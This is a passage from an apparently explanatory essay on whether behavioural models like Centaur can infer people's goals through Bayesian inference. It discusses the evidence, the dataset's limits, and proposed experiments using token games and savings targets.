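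A designer could then try to use a model like Centaur as the planner. The machine would describe a person's situation in text, add each possible goal in turn, and use the model to estimate how probable the person's actions would be given that goal. It could use Bayes' rule to turn these estimates into probabilities for the goals. This resembles the first algorithm of Shah and colleagues, which learned a planner from tasks with known rewards, except that the training data would come from thousands of real people.

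The method works only if the model's predictions change enough when the stated goal changes. Suppose a person takes the same action ten times. If the model gives the action a probability of 73% under one goal and 27% under the other, the ten actions favour the first goal by about 21,000 to 1. If the model relies mainly on habits in the sequence of answers, it might give probabilities of 60% and 58%, and the same actions would favour the first goal by only 1.4 to 1. Both models could predict the person's next action fairly well. The tests by Liu and Ding give some reason to fear that Centaur is closer to the second case, but they didn't measure this directly, because their misleading instruction was an order to press a key, not a goal that participants had pursued.

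Applying the method to everyday goals requires further extrapolation. Laboratory participants usually learn the result of a choice within seconds, whereas the student waits weeks to find out that the paper is late. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 consists largely of learning and decision-making tasks, and that its participants come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The dataset also leaves out most experiments that are hard to express in words.

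Centaur predicted choices well in some tasks without an obvious right answer, such as moral decisions, so its accuracy isn't limited to games played for points. But those tests, like the main tests of the mixture of theories and the tiny networks, scored predictions rather than inferences about preferences. Liu and colleagues did test inferences about preferences, but in abstract problems that they caution may not represent real situations. So there is only weak evidence that any of these models can identify people's everyday goals.

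### Changing the goal and hiding it

Researchers could first test whether a large model responds to goals as people do. They could invent a task unlike anything in its training data, in which players collect red and blue tokens. They would pay one group for red tokens, another for blue and a third for finishing with equal numbers, then give the model the rules and payoffs but none of the players' moves. If the model predicted how each group played, including its typical mistakes, it would be acting as a planner and not just continuing a pattern.

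They could then hide the payoffs and have the large model infer them from the players' moves. They could run the same test using noisy rationality and a planner with a few hand-written biases. The task should include a trap that leads most people to act against their own interests, since all three methods may infer the right payoffs when people play well. If the large model were the most accurate across many unfamiliar tasks, designers would have good reason to start from it.

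For everyday goals, researchers could ask volunteers to share their spending records and write down how much they want to save over the next six months. The models being compared would see the spending but not the targets. Suppose a model trained on large behavioural datasets consistently came closer to the targets than one that assumed noisy rationality, and most volunteers still endorsed their targets at the end of the six months. The trained model would then have inferred something about people's goals that their spending alone didn't show.
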